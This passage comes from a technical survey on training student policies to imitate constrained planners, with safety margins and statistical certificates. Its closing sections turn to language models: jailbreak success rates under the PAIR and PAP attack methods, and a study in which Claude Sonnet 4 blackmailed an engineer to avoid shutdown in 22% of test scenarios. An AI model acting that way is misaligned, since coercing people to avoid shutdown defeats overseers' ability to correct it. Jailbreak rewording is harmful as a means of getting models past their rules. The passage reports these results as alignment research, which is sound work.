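An engineer could instead use the planner's action at the nearest state in the feasible set. For the cart, that state lies on the braking curve, where the planner brakes fully, which is also the best action at 3.6 m. In other cases, the action could be a bad one. If a car is slightly too close to an obstacle to steer around it, the nearest feasible state may be one in which steering still works. The student would then learn to steer, even though braking would make the collision less severe.

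A planner with a guardrail cost still returns an action when the state is outside the feasible set, but the student also copies any constraint violations the planner accepts.

The student can also stop acting when it has no reliable guidance. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies students that enter a changed environment for which they have no expert actions. The method compares the student's policy with a few others that fit the training data equally well, and stops the student at the first state where any of them differs. The analysis counts no penalty after that point, which suits a robot that can stand still, but a cart moving at 4 m/s travels another 4 m before it stops.

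### Avoiding crashes while collecting corrections

DAgger puts a partly trained student in control of the machine. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but collecting corrections on a real vehicle would mean crashing it.

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, adds a safety network that predicts whether the student's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If so, the expert takes over driving, and its action in that state is added to the training set. In their tests, the expert was a rule-based driver in a racing simulator, and the student worked from camera images.

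On test tracks that the student had not trained on, even a student trained by behavior cloning drove perfectly when the safety network could hand control to the rule-based driver, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the student drove perfectly by itself. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, probably because it chose them at random, while SafeDAgger kept only the states in which the safety network classified the student as unsafe.

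"Safe" here means only that the student's steering is close to the expert's, with a squared error threshold of 0.0025. Braking didn't count. If an engineer applied the same threshold to the cart's acceleration in m/s², the student that brakes at 1.96 instead of 2 would pass with a squared error of 0.0016 but still hit the wall. The expert also has to take over while it can still prevent the crash. In one further run, the safety network predicted the student's errors a second in advance, and the results were similar.

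Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, never let the student act during training. An MPC planner controls the machine throughout, but it imitates the student where this costs little. In state $x_t$, where the student receives the observation $o_t$, the planner chooses its own policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$
J_t(\pi \mid x_t) \;+\; \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(u \mid x_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(u \mid o_t)\big) .
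$$

The first term is the expected cost of the task from that state on. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how much the planner's distribution of actions differs from that of the student $\pi_\theta$. When the student's action is harmless, the planner acts similarly and so reaches states like those the student would reach. When the student is about to hit something, the first term dominates and the planner avoids the obstacle. The training examples contain the action the planner would choose without the second term, rather than the action it takes. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is behavior cloning, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches DAgger.

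Kahn and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter that flew through a winding canyon at 6 m/s and a forest at 2 m/s. The planner had access to the true state, while the student received only the quadcopter's orientation and velocities and either laser distances or a tiny camera image. During training, PLATO crashed less than once per two-minute round on average, about as rarely as the planner did when it wasn't imitating the student. DAgger crashed far more often once the student chose most of the actions. The difference was especially clear when the quadcopter moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training, because a student trained only in the canyon could not fly among trees. Some versions of DAgger eventually produced students that flew about as long without crashing, but they took more rounds.

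PLATO's theoretical bound has the same dependence on $T$ as DAgger's, including the worst case in which mistakes cannot be undone. The bound also requires the planner to stay close to the student in every state, and closer for longer runs. This conflicts with safety during training, which depends on the planner departing from the student near obstacles. When the student is about to crash, no choice of $\lambda$ keeps the planner both safe and close to the student. In the experiments, Kahn and colleagues raised $\lambda$ until the planner's performance began to suffer. Their planner penalized coming too close to an obstacle but had no hard constraint against collisions.

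### A constraint guarantee for linear systems

Ahn and colleagues combine correction with a planner that leaves room for error, and prove that the resulting student obeys the constraints with high probability. They consider machines with a known linear model, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, and a planner with a quadratic cost.

Their method builds on forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced before DAgger. Forward training produces a separate policy for each time step. The engineer draws many starting states, computes the planner's action in each, and trains the first policy on these pairs. The engineer then draws new starting states, lets the first policy act for one step, and trains the second policy on the planner's actions in the resulting states. The third policy is trained on states that the first two produce, and so on. In use, each policy acts on the same distribution of states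 it was trained on, so the student's own errors cause no covariate shift.

A run of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, but Ahn and colleagues avoid this by switching to a linear controller near the target. There, the planner's constraints are inactive, and with a suitable terminal cost and terminal set its action is a fixed linear function of the state, $u = Kx$. In some region around the target, this controller satisfies all the constraints and keeps the state inside the region. At the end of each training stage, the engineer runs the policies learned so far from a set of test starts. Once every test run ends inside the region, training stops, and the linear controller is used for the rest of the run. The number of policies then depends on how long the machine takes to reach the region, not on the length of the run.

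The guarantee also depends on which planner the student copies. Ahn and colleagues use a robust planner, which plans against stricter limits so that it keeps the real ones despite any disturbance up to a size $\eta$. If the student's action differs from this planner's action $\pi(x_t)$ by an error $e_t$, the next state is

$$
x_{t+1} = A x_t + B\,\pi(x_t) + B e_t .
$$

The machine therefore moves exactly as if the planner were in control and a disturbance $Be_t$ had pushed it. As long as that disturbance never exceeds $\eta$, the planner's guarantee applies to the student's run. The machine also stays where the robust planner has a legal plan, so the planner can always supply a correction.

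Ahn and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the student's error stays small enough at every step with high probability. Let $\delta$ be the failure rate the engineer chooses. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, training produces a student that breaks no constraint from at least a fraction $1-2\delta$ of starting states. For $\delta = 1\%$, these figures are 97% and 98%.

The proof needs several assumptions besides the linear model:

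- The model has to be exact, and no outside disturbances act on the machine.
- The starting states come from the same distribution in training and in use, and all of them have a legal plan under the stricter limits.
- The family of candidate policies contains the robust planner's own policy, and training finds a policy that matches the planner on every example.
- Every candidate obeys the action limits, which clipping can ensure.

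The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. Suppose actions go up to 2 m/s², the planner tolerates errors of 0.04 m/s², runs last 100 steps, and there are a million candidate policies. For $\delta = 1\%$, each stage then requires about 21 billion runs, and reducing $\delta$ tenfold multiplies that number by roughly 140.

Their simulations used a few hundred runs on systems with three or five state variables that were unstable without control. The states had to stay between −100 and 100 and the single action between −10 and 10. With three state variables, policies from forward training had an average cost less than 1.2 times the planner's in every setting, while policies from behavior cloning had more than 40 times the planner's cost even with 900 recorded runs. With five state variables, forward training with 450 runs kept the cost below 1.13 times the planner's, while behavior cloning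 with 900 runs led to more than 240 times the planner's cost. In sample trajectories, the cloned policy's small errors add up until the state reaches a region from which the policy can't bring it back.

Switching to the linear formula saved a lot of data. On the system with five variables, the switch came after 12 steps, and 180 runs were enough to bring the cost to about 1.03 times the planner's. Without the switch, forward training used 210 runs and its cost was about 35 times the planner's.

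These results are strong evidence that correction can prevent compounding errors, but they do not directly test the constraint guarantee. Ahn and colleagues also measured how often the students satisfied the constraints during the test runs, but the simulated planner lacked the terminal set that the theorem requires. On several systems with two state variables, they saw little difference between forward training and behavior cloning.

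### Corrections for language-model agents

Researchers now use the same idea to train language-model agents, with a stronger language model as the expert instead of a planner. These agents carry out a task over many turns by running commands, reading the results and editing files. The experiments measure whether the agent completes its task, so they are evidence about covariate shift and not about constraints.

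In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the working histories of expert models with those of students trained on expert runs. The histories diverged sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, and kept diverging after that. In their correction method, the student starts to fix a software bug, and the expert takes over after a random number of turns and finishes the fix. The student then trains on the expert's turns, but only from runs in which the final code passes all the tests, which excludes bugs the expert could not fix after taking over.

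Lauffer and colleagues tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of them at first and 36.0% after further training on 3,000 complete expert runs. With 961 corrected runs and 961 complete expert runs, it solved 39.0%. When training also included the student's own turns, nearly all the benefit of the corrected runs disappeared. They note that DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to their method, because the expert's turns after the switch lead to states that the student might not reach.

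Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, with the teacher's share falling over time, and the student learns from what the teacher would have done at every turn. They compared this with several alternatives on 466 of the same issues, using two small students:

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
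|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student carries out the whole run and the teacher scores each piece of text it produces. Li and colleagues attribute the method's slower start to weak students getting stuck early, which leaves the teacher scoring mostly runs with little chance of success. The smaller student's disagreement with the teacher, measured in situations the student had reached, fell and then rose again during plain imitation, but fell and stayed low with DAgger. The students trained with reinforcement learning saw far fewer tasks than the others.

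*LLM4Cov* (2026) applies a related approach to agents that write test programs and collects training runs in stages to keep up with changes in the student.

A language model is a less dependable source of corrections than a planner in one respect, because it nearly always produces some answer. A planner with hard constraints reports that no legal plan exists when the state is outside its feasible set, so the engineer knows that a correction is missing. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student when the teacher has to continue from the student's mistakes.

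### The training target is still an action

A correction gives the student the planner's action in a state that the recordings lacked, but not the limit behind that action. Squared error also still gives dangerous and harmless errors of the same size equal weight. This may be why Ghezzi and colleagues' pole-balancing students broke limits even though they were trained on states that students had reached.

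The planner's corrections also teach students about a constraint only if the students reach states where it is active. If every run ends 60 m from the line, more rounds of DAgger add no information about the wall.

When the track gets wet, both the corrections and the original recordings go out of date. An engineer can save some work by keeping the recorded states and recomputing the planner's actions with the new braking limit. But the cart now needs twice the distance to stop, so no legal plan exists from many of the old states near the wall.

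## Planning with a safety margin for the student's errors

A student always makes some copying error, but an engineer can build a planner that tolerates errors up to a chosen size. In Ahn and colleagues' method for linear machines, the student's error acts on the machine like an outside disturbance, so a planner that withstands disturbances also withstands the student's error. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to nonlinear machines. The engineer picks the largest allowed error, η, and designs a planner that keeps its constraints despite any error up to η. The student then learns from that planner, and a test checks whether the student's error stays below η.

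### Reserving room for the error

Suppose the braking command from the cart's student may differ from the planner's by up to η = 0.04 m/s². The planner commands at most 1.96 m/s² of braking, so that the student's command can't exceed the real limit of 2 m/s². The student may also brake too softly, so only 1.92 m/s² of braking is guaranteed. The feasible set shrinks from $v^2 \le 4d$ to $v^2 \le 3.84d$, and at 10 m/s the cart has to start braking 26.04 m from the wall instead of 25 m.

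Most nonlinear machines have no such simple formula, so the engineer needs a bound on how far errors can carry the machine over the length of a plan. The simplest bound assumes that any gap between two runs may grow by a factor $L$ at every step. If each error moves the next state by up to $w$, the deviation after $k$ steps is at most

$$
w\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = w\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1} .
$$

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) both use margins of this form. With $L = 1.1$, the margin after 180 steps is about 280 million times the margin after one step. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an older method of this kind would have required a student error below $10^{-41}$ in their test case.

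Their method avoids this growth because the machine can correct a deviation in later steps. They assume that some feedback law brings any two nearby runs closer together, by a factor of $\sqrt\rho$ per step with $\rho < 1$. The planner then multiplies the limits for step $k$ of its plan by $1-\epsilon_k$, where

$$
\epsilon_k = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}
$$

and $\epsilon$ is proportional to η.

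With these margins, the shifted-plan argument for recursive feasibility works again. Suppose the student's action differs slightly from the planner's, so the machine misses the predicted state. If the feedback law steers it back towards the old plan, the deviation $k$ steps later is at most $\epsilon\sqrt\rho^{\,k}$, as a fraction of the limit. The old plan kept a margin of $\epsilon_{k+1}$ at that point, because it reached it after $k+1$ steps. The new plan needs only $\epsilon_k$, which is smaller by exactly $\epsilon\sqrt\rho^{\,k}$. With a suitable terminal set, the planner therefore has a plan that satisfies the constraints from whatever state the student's action led to.

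Hertneck and colleagues' theorem follows from this. If the student's error never exceeds η, a machine that starts in any state where the tightened planner has a legal plan satisfies all its constraints from then on and settles near its target. The proof requires an exact model and an η small enough for the feedback law and the terminal set to absorb.

### A worked case: a chemical reactor

Hertneck and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, and one action, the flow of coolant. The task was to hold the reactor at an operating point that is unstable without control. They used a planning horizon of 180 steps and set η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the permitted range of coolant flow.

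To produce the training data, they solved the planner's problem on a grid of states with about 1,600 points along each axis, and 1.6 million of those states had a legal plan. The student network had fewer than 3,000 weights. It took 3 ms per decision, while the planner took 0.71 s on average, too long for a reactor that requires a decision every 0.1 s. The whole procedure, including the test, took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

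For the test, they drew random starting states from the feasible set and let the student control the simulated reactor until it reached the terminal set. A run passed only if the student's action stayed within η of the planner's in every state along the way. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed and about 45 failed. A failed run may still have obeyed the constraints, because the margin allows for the worst possible error at every step.

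Hoeffding's inequality turns this pass rate into a guarantee. If $\mu$ is the true probability that a run passes and $\tilde\mu$ is the fraction that passed among $p$ independent runs, then

$$
\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge h\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2ph^2} .
$$

Setting the right-hand side to 1% with $p = 34{,}980$ gives $h = \sqrt{\ln 200 / (2 \cdot 34{,}980)} \approx 0.0087$. So with 99% confidence, $\mu$ is at least $0.9987 - 0.0087 = 0.99$, which means that at least 99% of runs from randomly drawn starting states are safe.

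The inequality is conservative when nearly every run passes. An exact binomial calculation with the same counts gives a lower bound of about 99.8%. But the 99% confidence applies to a single test planned in advance. Under the recipe, the engineer can add runs or retrain the student after a failed test, and each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The engineer can correct for this by dividing the 1% risk among the planned attempts. With ten attempts, each attempt needs about 43% more runs for the same $h$.

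*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* applied the same kind of test to a policy for a real impact wrench. With 35,000 simulated runs, the lower bound was 97.1%, just above the required 97.0%. The policy also kept the constraints when run on the physical wrench.

### What the certificate covers

The reactor's certificate applies to runs whose starting states come from the same distribution as those in the test. Up to 1% of these runs may fail, and the failures could all come from one small region. Suppose a cart's student has a valid certificate but fails whenever the starting speed is in the top 1% of those tested. If somebody always releases the cart at top speed, every run fails. If no group of starting states is more than $K$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate is at most $K$ times 1%. For starting states spread evenly over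 a tenth of the tested region, $K$ is 10, so the guarantee drops from 99% to 90%.

Long runs don't weaken the certificate, because each test run continues to the terminal set, where a simple controller with its own guarantee can take over. But the 1% applies to every new start, so a machine that starts 100 times a day could fail once a day on average.

Several changes void the certificate:

- **The machine changes.** The test simulates the planner's own model, so it covers the real machine only if the model is accurate. The wet track takes away 1 m/s² of braking, 25 times the error that the cart's planner allowed for.
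- **The constraints change.** If somebody moves the wall and the student doesn't measure its distance, the student still keeps its margin from the old position.
- **The student changes.** Retraining the network, or rounding its weights to fit a cheaper processor, produces a different policy that needs its own test.
- **The measurements are wrong.** Yu and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller measures the state instantly and exactly. For the cart at 10 m/s, a distance sensor that reads 1 m too high would use up almost the entire 1.04 m margin before the student made any error.

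### A robot arm that did not pass

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied the recipe to a real robot arm that follows a moving target. They reserved part of the margin for differences between the model and the arm and left the rest for the student's error. For the cart, a total allowance of 0.04 m/s² would leave 0.03 for the student if the brakes might be 0.01 weaker than the model assumes. The largest mismatch they measured on the arm was 0.06, and they designed their first planner for 0.1. In thousands of runs with that planner in control, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle.

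A margin for model errors doesn't protect against copying errors unless the engineer makes it large enough to cover both. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a student that copied a robust planner for a polymerisation reactor by ordinary regression. The student's average constraint violation was small but about ten times the planner's.

The arm's student had 11 inputs: four joint angles, four joint speeds and three target coordinates. To make learning easier, Nubert and colleagues dropped the external obstacles and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself. They trained a network with about 5 million weights on about 50 million examples, but only about 90% of the sampled points met the error limit.

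The certificate requires the student to meet the limit at every step of a run. If the student met it at 90% of points and errors at different steps were independent, only 12% of 20-step runs would pass, and 20 steps take 0.8 s on this arm. Errors at neighbouring steps are probably related, so the true share may be higher, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90% of points is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole runs.

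They saw no failures when the student controlled the real arm, although its commands sometimes exceeded the input limits. They attribute the excess mainly to measurement noise, which a strong feedback term amplified. The student also responded within 40 ms, while the planner took 400 to 800 ms and lagged behind moving targets.

Certified students have generally handled only small problems. In Gonzalez Arango and colleagues' review, no method with guarantees handled more than eight state variables unless it still ran an optimiser during operation.

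### Why extra state variables are so expensive

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so a test with 35,000 runs would be as informative for the arm as for the reactor. The hard part is training a student accurate enough to pass the test.

The student needs recordings close to every state it may visit. Let $L_\pi$ and $L_s$ be the fastest rates at which the planner's and the student's actions change with the state. Suppose the student's error is at most $e_0$ in the recorded states, and no state is farther than $r$ from a recorded one. The error is then at most

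$$
e_0 + (L_\pi + L_s)\,r
$$

everywhere. Alsmeier and colleagues build a certificate from coverage and rates of change like these instead of from random test runs. Their certificate has no 1% of exceptions, but it needs large datasets, and they demonstrate it on a reactor with four state variables.

Halving $r$ doubles the number of grid points along every axis. The table shows the number of points in two full grids, one as dense as the grid for Hertneck and colleagues' reactor and one very coarse.

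| Inputs | States at 1,600 per axis | Planner time at 0.71 s per state | States at 10 per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 million | 21 days | 100 |
| 3 | 4.1 billion | 92 years | 1,000 |
| 4 | 6.6 trillion | 147,000 years | 10,000 |
| 11 | $1.8 \times 10^{35}$ | $4 \times 10^{27}$ years | 100 billion |

The arm's 50 million examples would fill a grid with only five points per axis. A student can do better than one would expect from so coarse a grid, because it interpolates between examples and its runs visit only part of the state space. Nubert and colleagues therefore took some of their examples from whole runs and the rest from random states.

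More examples don't help where the planner's action jumps, because a student whose action changes continuously must differ greatly from the planner near the jump. The cart's student can therefore fail the test even if its only error is to brake early, which is safe. To get a certificate, the engineer would need a planner that applies the brakes gradually.

### What the margin costs

A larger η makes the student easier to train but the planner more cautious. At 25 m from the wall, a cart can safely travel at up to 10 m/s with no margin, 9.8 m/s with η = 0.04, and 7.1 m/s with η = 0.5. With η = 1, no moving cart would be safe, because the planner could command at most 1 m/s² of braking and the student might not brake at all.

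For the reactor, even a tiny η leads to a large margin because the margin builds up over 180 steps. Hertneck and colleagues' values, $\epsilon = 0.0022$ and $\rho = 0.9913$, tighten the limits by 2% after 10 steps, 16% after 90 and 27% at the end of the plan, where the permitted range of each state variable has shrunk from ±0.2 to about ±0.145. At this rate, an η of 0.019, still less than 1% of the coolant range, would leave no permitted states at the end of the plan.

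The tightening affects the later steps of a plan most. At the first step $\epsilon_0 = 0$, so the planner can use the full range of actions except for the η it reserves. But the plan must also satisfy the tighter limits at later steps, so some starting states that the original planner could handle no longer have a legal plan.

An engineer can also find a suitable margin by trial. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Karg and others that trains several students, each on a planner with a different margin, and counts how often each student breaks the constraints in test runs. This measures violations directly, so it doesn't fail a student for harmless errors. But it requires a new set of planner solutions for every margin, and Gonzalez Arango and colleagues see no compelling reason to prefer it.

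### Matching the planner's slope

Hertneck and colleagues' recipe finds out only after training whether the student's error is small in the states it reaches. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, make a small error there more likely from the start, using only the expert's runs. Their method, Taylor Series Imitation Learning, trains the student to match both the expert's action and the way that action changes with the state. In its simplest form, the loss for one recorded run is

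$$
\max_k \big\|\pi(x_k)-\pi^*(x_k)\big\| \;+\; \max_k \Big\|\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}(x_k)-\frac{\partial \pi^*}{\partial x}(x_k)\Big\| .
$$

The second term would distinguish the two machines with identical recordings, because the expert's slope in $y$ is −1.25 on machine 1 and 0.9375 on machine 2. On either machine, $y$ shrinks if the student's slope is roughly right.

A similar argument works for other machines if the expert is stable. Suppose that action errors of at most $e$ never move the expert's run by more than $\gamma e$, however long the run. On the expert's own states, let the student's action be off by at most $e_0$ and its slope by at most $e_1$. At a distance $r$ from the expert's path, the student's error is then at most $e_0 + e_1 r + Lr^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the slopes of both policies change. This gives

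$$
r \;\le\; \gamma\,(e_0 + e_1 r + L r^2) .
$$

If $e_1 \le 1/(4\gamma)$ and $e_0 \le 1/(16\gamma^2 L)$, the student stays within $8\gamma e_0$ of the expert's run. For example, with $\gamma = 5$ and $L = 1$, a slope error $e_1$ of up to 0.05 and an action error $e_0$ of 0.001 keep the student within 0.04. Plain behavior cloning reduces $e_0$ but doesn't control $e_1$. Once $\gamma e_1$ exceeds 1, the inequality no longer limits $r$.

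On several simulated robot tasks, adding the slope terms improved behavior cloning, DAgger and a method that adds noise to the expert's actions. If the expert is sufficiently stable and its policy is among the candidates, the proven error bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs.

### Smoothing the planner

A planner can give the student its slope as well as its action, but the slope jumps where a constraint becomes active. In their later work on smoothed MPC, Pfrommer and colleagues warn that a student that misses such a jump can become unstable. Their smoothed planner replaces each constraint with a penalty of $-\beta \log(s)$, where $s$ is the distance to the limit. The smoothed planner's slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the original planner's pieces, so it changes gradually.

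The penalty also creates a margin. In the earlier toy problem, a hard constraint made the planner stop exactly at the line. The logarithmic penalty makes it stop 4.8 cm before the line at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.5 cm before it at $\beta = 0.01$. A larger $\beta$ makes the planner smoother and the margin wider, but moves the plan further from the best one. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the planned actions differ from the original planner's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\beta$. They also prove a lower bound on the plan's distance from every limit.

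Together with the stability argument, this gives another way to guarantee that the student obeys the limits, provided the planner stays more than $8\gamma e_0$ away from them. The engineer then doesn't need to test the student's own runs. But the smoothing results apply only to linear machines, and the guarantee assumes that training makes both the action and slope errors small on new runs of the planner.

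Pfrommer and colleagues tested the smoothing on a system with two state variables, using 20 to 50 recorded runs. They compared it with averaging the planner's actions over randomly shifted states. When the smoothing was strong, students followed the planner with the logarithmic penalty more closely than they followed the averaged one.

### When the environment changes too

Neither slope matching nor smoothing protects against a gust of wind that wasn't in the model. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, deal with the student's errors and changes in the environment together. Their method adds three elements to Taylor Series Imitation Learning:

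- During operation, an adaptive controller compares the measured state with a prediction, estimates the disturbance from the difference and counteracts it.
- During training, the student learns to match the expert in the worst states within a radius $R$ of the expert's path. The expert's actions there aren't available, so the method estimates them from the recorded actions and slopes.
- A penalty in the loss discourages actions whose predicted next state comes too close to a limit. With $n$ limits and an accepted risk $\delta$, the required distance is $R/\sqrt{\delta/n}$. For two limits and a risk of 5%, that is $6.3R$.

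They tested the method on a simulated drone with 12 state variables. The expert flew a circle of radius 0.8, and the drone had to keep both horizontal coordinates at or below 0.8. A circle of that radius around the origin touches both limits, so it leaves no room for error at those points. Training used ten expert runs of 150 points each.

A student trained only by Taylor Series Imitation Learning followed the circle well when there were no disturbances. With disturbances, it drifted off the path, and adding the adaptive controller brought it closer. The drone entered the forbidden region in all three cases. With the full method, it flew inside the circle near the limits and avoided the region, while staying close to the expert's path elsewhere.

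The drone's student has no certificate like the reactor's. The safety penalty is one term in the training loss, so the imitation terms can outweigh it, and it is computed only one step ahead from states on the expert's path. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose $R$ by experiment, because the theoretical value depends on the finished policy, and training that policy requires a value for $R$.

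## Giving the student the constraint in training or checking it at run time

A safety margin absorbs errors up to a size the engineer chose in advance, but it does not give the student the constraint. Engineers can add the constraint during training, through the loss or through richer examples. They can also leave the student unchanged and check its choices before the machine acts on them.

### Penalising predicted violations

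An engineer who wants the student to avoid violations, and not only to copy actions, can add a term to the behavior cloning loss. Let $f$ be the planner's model and let $c(x)$ be a function that is positive only when the state $x$ is unsafe. The student then minimises

$$
\sum_i \big\|\pi(x_i)-\pi^*(x_i)\big\|^2 \;+\; w \sum_i \max\big\{0,\; c\big(f(x_i,\pi(x_i))\big)\big\} .
$$

The second sum predicts where each of the student's actions leads and adds a charge, with weight $w$, if the result is unsafe.

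For the cart, a useful choice is $c = v^2/4 - d$, the amount by which the stopping distance exceeds the distance left to the wall. At 10 m/s with 25 m to go, the student that brakes at 1.96 m/s² instead of 2 has a squared error of 0.0016. A tenth of a second later, its stopping distance exceeds the distance left by about 0.02 m, so with $w = 1$ its total loss is about 13 times the squared error alone. If a student brakes slightly too hard, its loss is only the squared error. The penalty therefore favors braking too hard over braking too gently, which squared error alone doesn't do. It doesn't conflict with copying, because the planner's own action makes both terms zero.

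If $c$ measured only whether the cart had crossed the line, the penalty would come too late. A cart moving at 4 m/s and making ten decisions a second would incur no penalty until it was within 0.4 m of the line, too close to brake in time. The engineer needs either a formula for the feasible set or a simulation in which the student drives for at least the two seconds that stopping takes.

Computing the penalty doesn't require the planner's action, so the engineer can use states that the planner never visited. This helps when the recordings end 60 m from the line, where the penalty is zero whatever the student does. If the engineer also trains the student in a state 4 m from the line at 4 m/s, holding speed leaves it 0.4 m less than it needs to stop, and the student learns to brake to avoid the penalty.

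The student's safety still depends on which states training includes. Suppose the student has learned to start braking at exactly the right distance at 3 m/s and 4 m/s, but training included no higher speeds. If it extrapolates linearly from those two distances, it will start braking a cart released at 5 m/s when the cart is 5.75 m from the line. The cart needs 6.25 m to stop, so it crosses the line at 1.4 m/s.

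*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) discusses several methods that put constraints into training. None guarantees anything about states not seen in training, and they are practical only for systems of limited size and few training points. Penalties can still make violations rarer, as they did for the pole-balancing students trained on the planner's own cost.

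### Copying the whole plan and its multipliers

Recording the whole plan rather than only its first action gives the student earlier evidence of the wall. A planner that looks four seconds ahead at 4 m/s includes some braking in its plan once the cart is within 20 m of the line, but the first action doesn't change until the cart is 4 m away. Recordings that end 60 m from the line contain no evidence of the wall, even if they include the whole plan.

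The planner's optimiser can also supply its multipliers, which show which constraints are active. They also provide a way to judge a plan without solving the planning problem. In the earlier toy problem, the planner minimises $(z-1)^2$ subject to $z \le 0$, where $z$ is how far past the line the cart stops. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$
\min_z \big[(z-1)^2 + \lambda z\big] \;=\; \lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} ,
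$$

and no legal plan can cost less than this, because $\lambda z$ is never positive when $z \le 0$. Suppose one network proposes $z = -0.05$ and another proposes $\lambda = 1.8$. The plan is legal and costs 1.1025, and the multiplier proves that every legal plan costs at least 0.99. The proposed plan is therefore at most 0.1125 worse than the best one.

In their review, Gonzalez Arango and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli that trains two such networks and calls a backup controller when a plan fails the test. The method ran ten times faster than the original planner on a car's chassis control system with four state variables. The networks needed 9 and 36 outputs even with a horizon of only three steps. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues think the method is unlikely to scale to larger problems.

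A student trained on whole plans still maps each state to a plan. It can output "hold speed for 1.5 seconds, then brake" without testing whether that plan stops the cart in time.

### Copying written reasons

A language model's rules are already in words, so a teacher can write down which rule it is applying. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that uses this. Earlier methods used written safety rules to label answers as good or bad, then trained the model on the labels alone. The model had to work out the rules from examples, much as the cart's student has to work out the wall from braking. The new method has four steps:

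1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules. It writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, and then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The rules are no longer in the prompt, so the student has to learn to recall them.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model scores the student's answers against the rules.

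OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and at answering harmless requests. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasons before it answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They trained two open 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests, paired with different kinds of answer. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after two automated attack methods, PAIR and PAP, reworded them.

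| Training answers | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from brief rules and example cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Models trained on plain refusals, without reasons, blocked more attacks in every comparison than models trained on reasoning from detailed rules, but they also refused many more harmless requests. A student that refuses everything fits 500 harmful requests perfectly, just as a cart that never moves obeys every wall constraint. Training on written reasons helped the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and example cases helped more than a long list of rules.

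### Has the student learned the reason?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that demonstrations work better when they include reasons. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. It did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. In these answers the model both behaved well and explained why, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

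Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with much less data, even though these examples never showed the model resisting a temptation of its own. Their effect depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. The rate was 19% without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written description of the character it wants Claude to have). Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that they don't fully understand why the method works.

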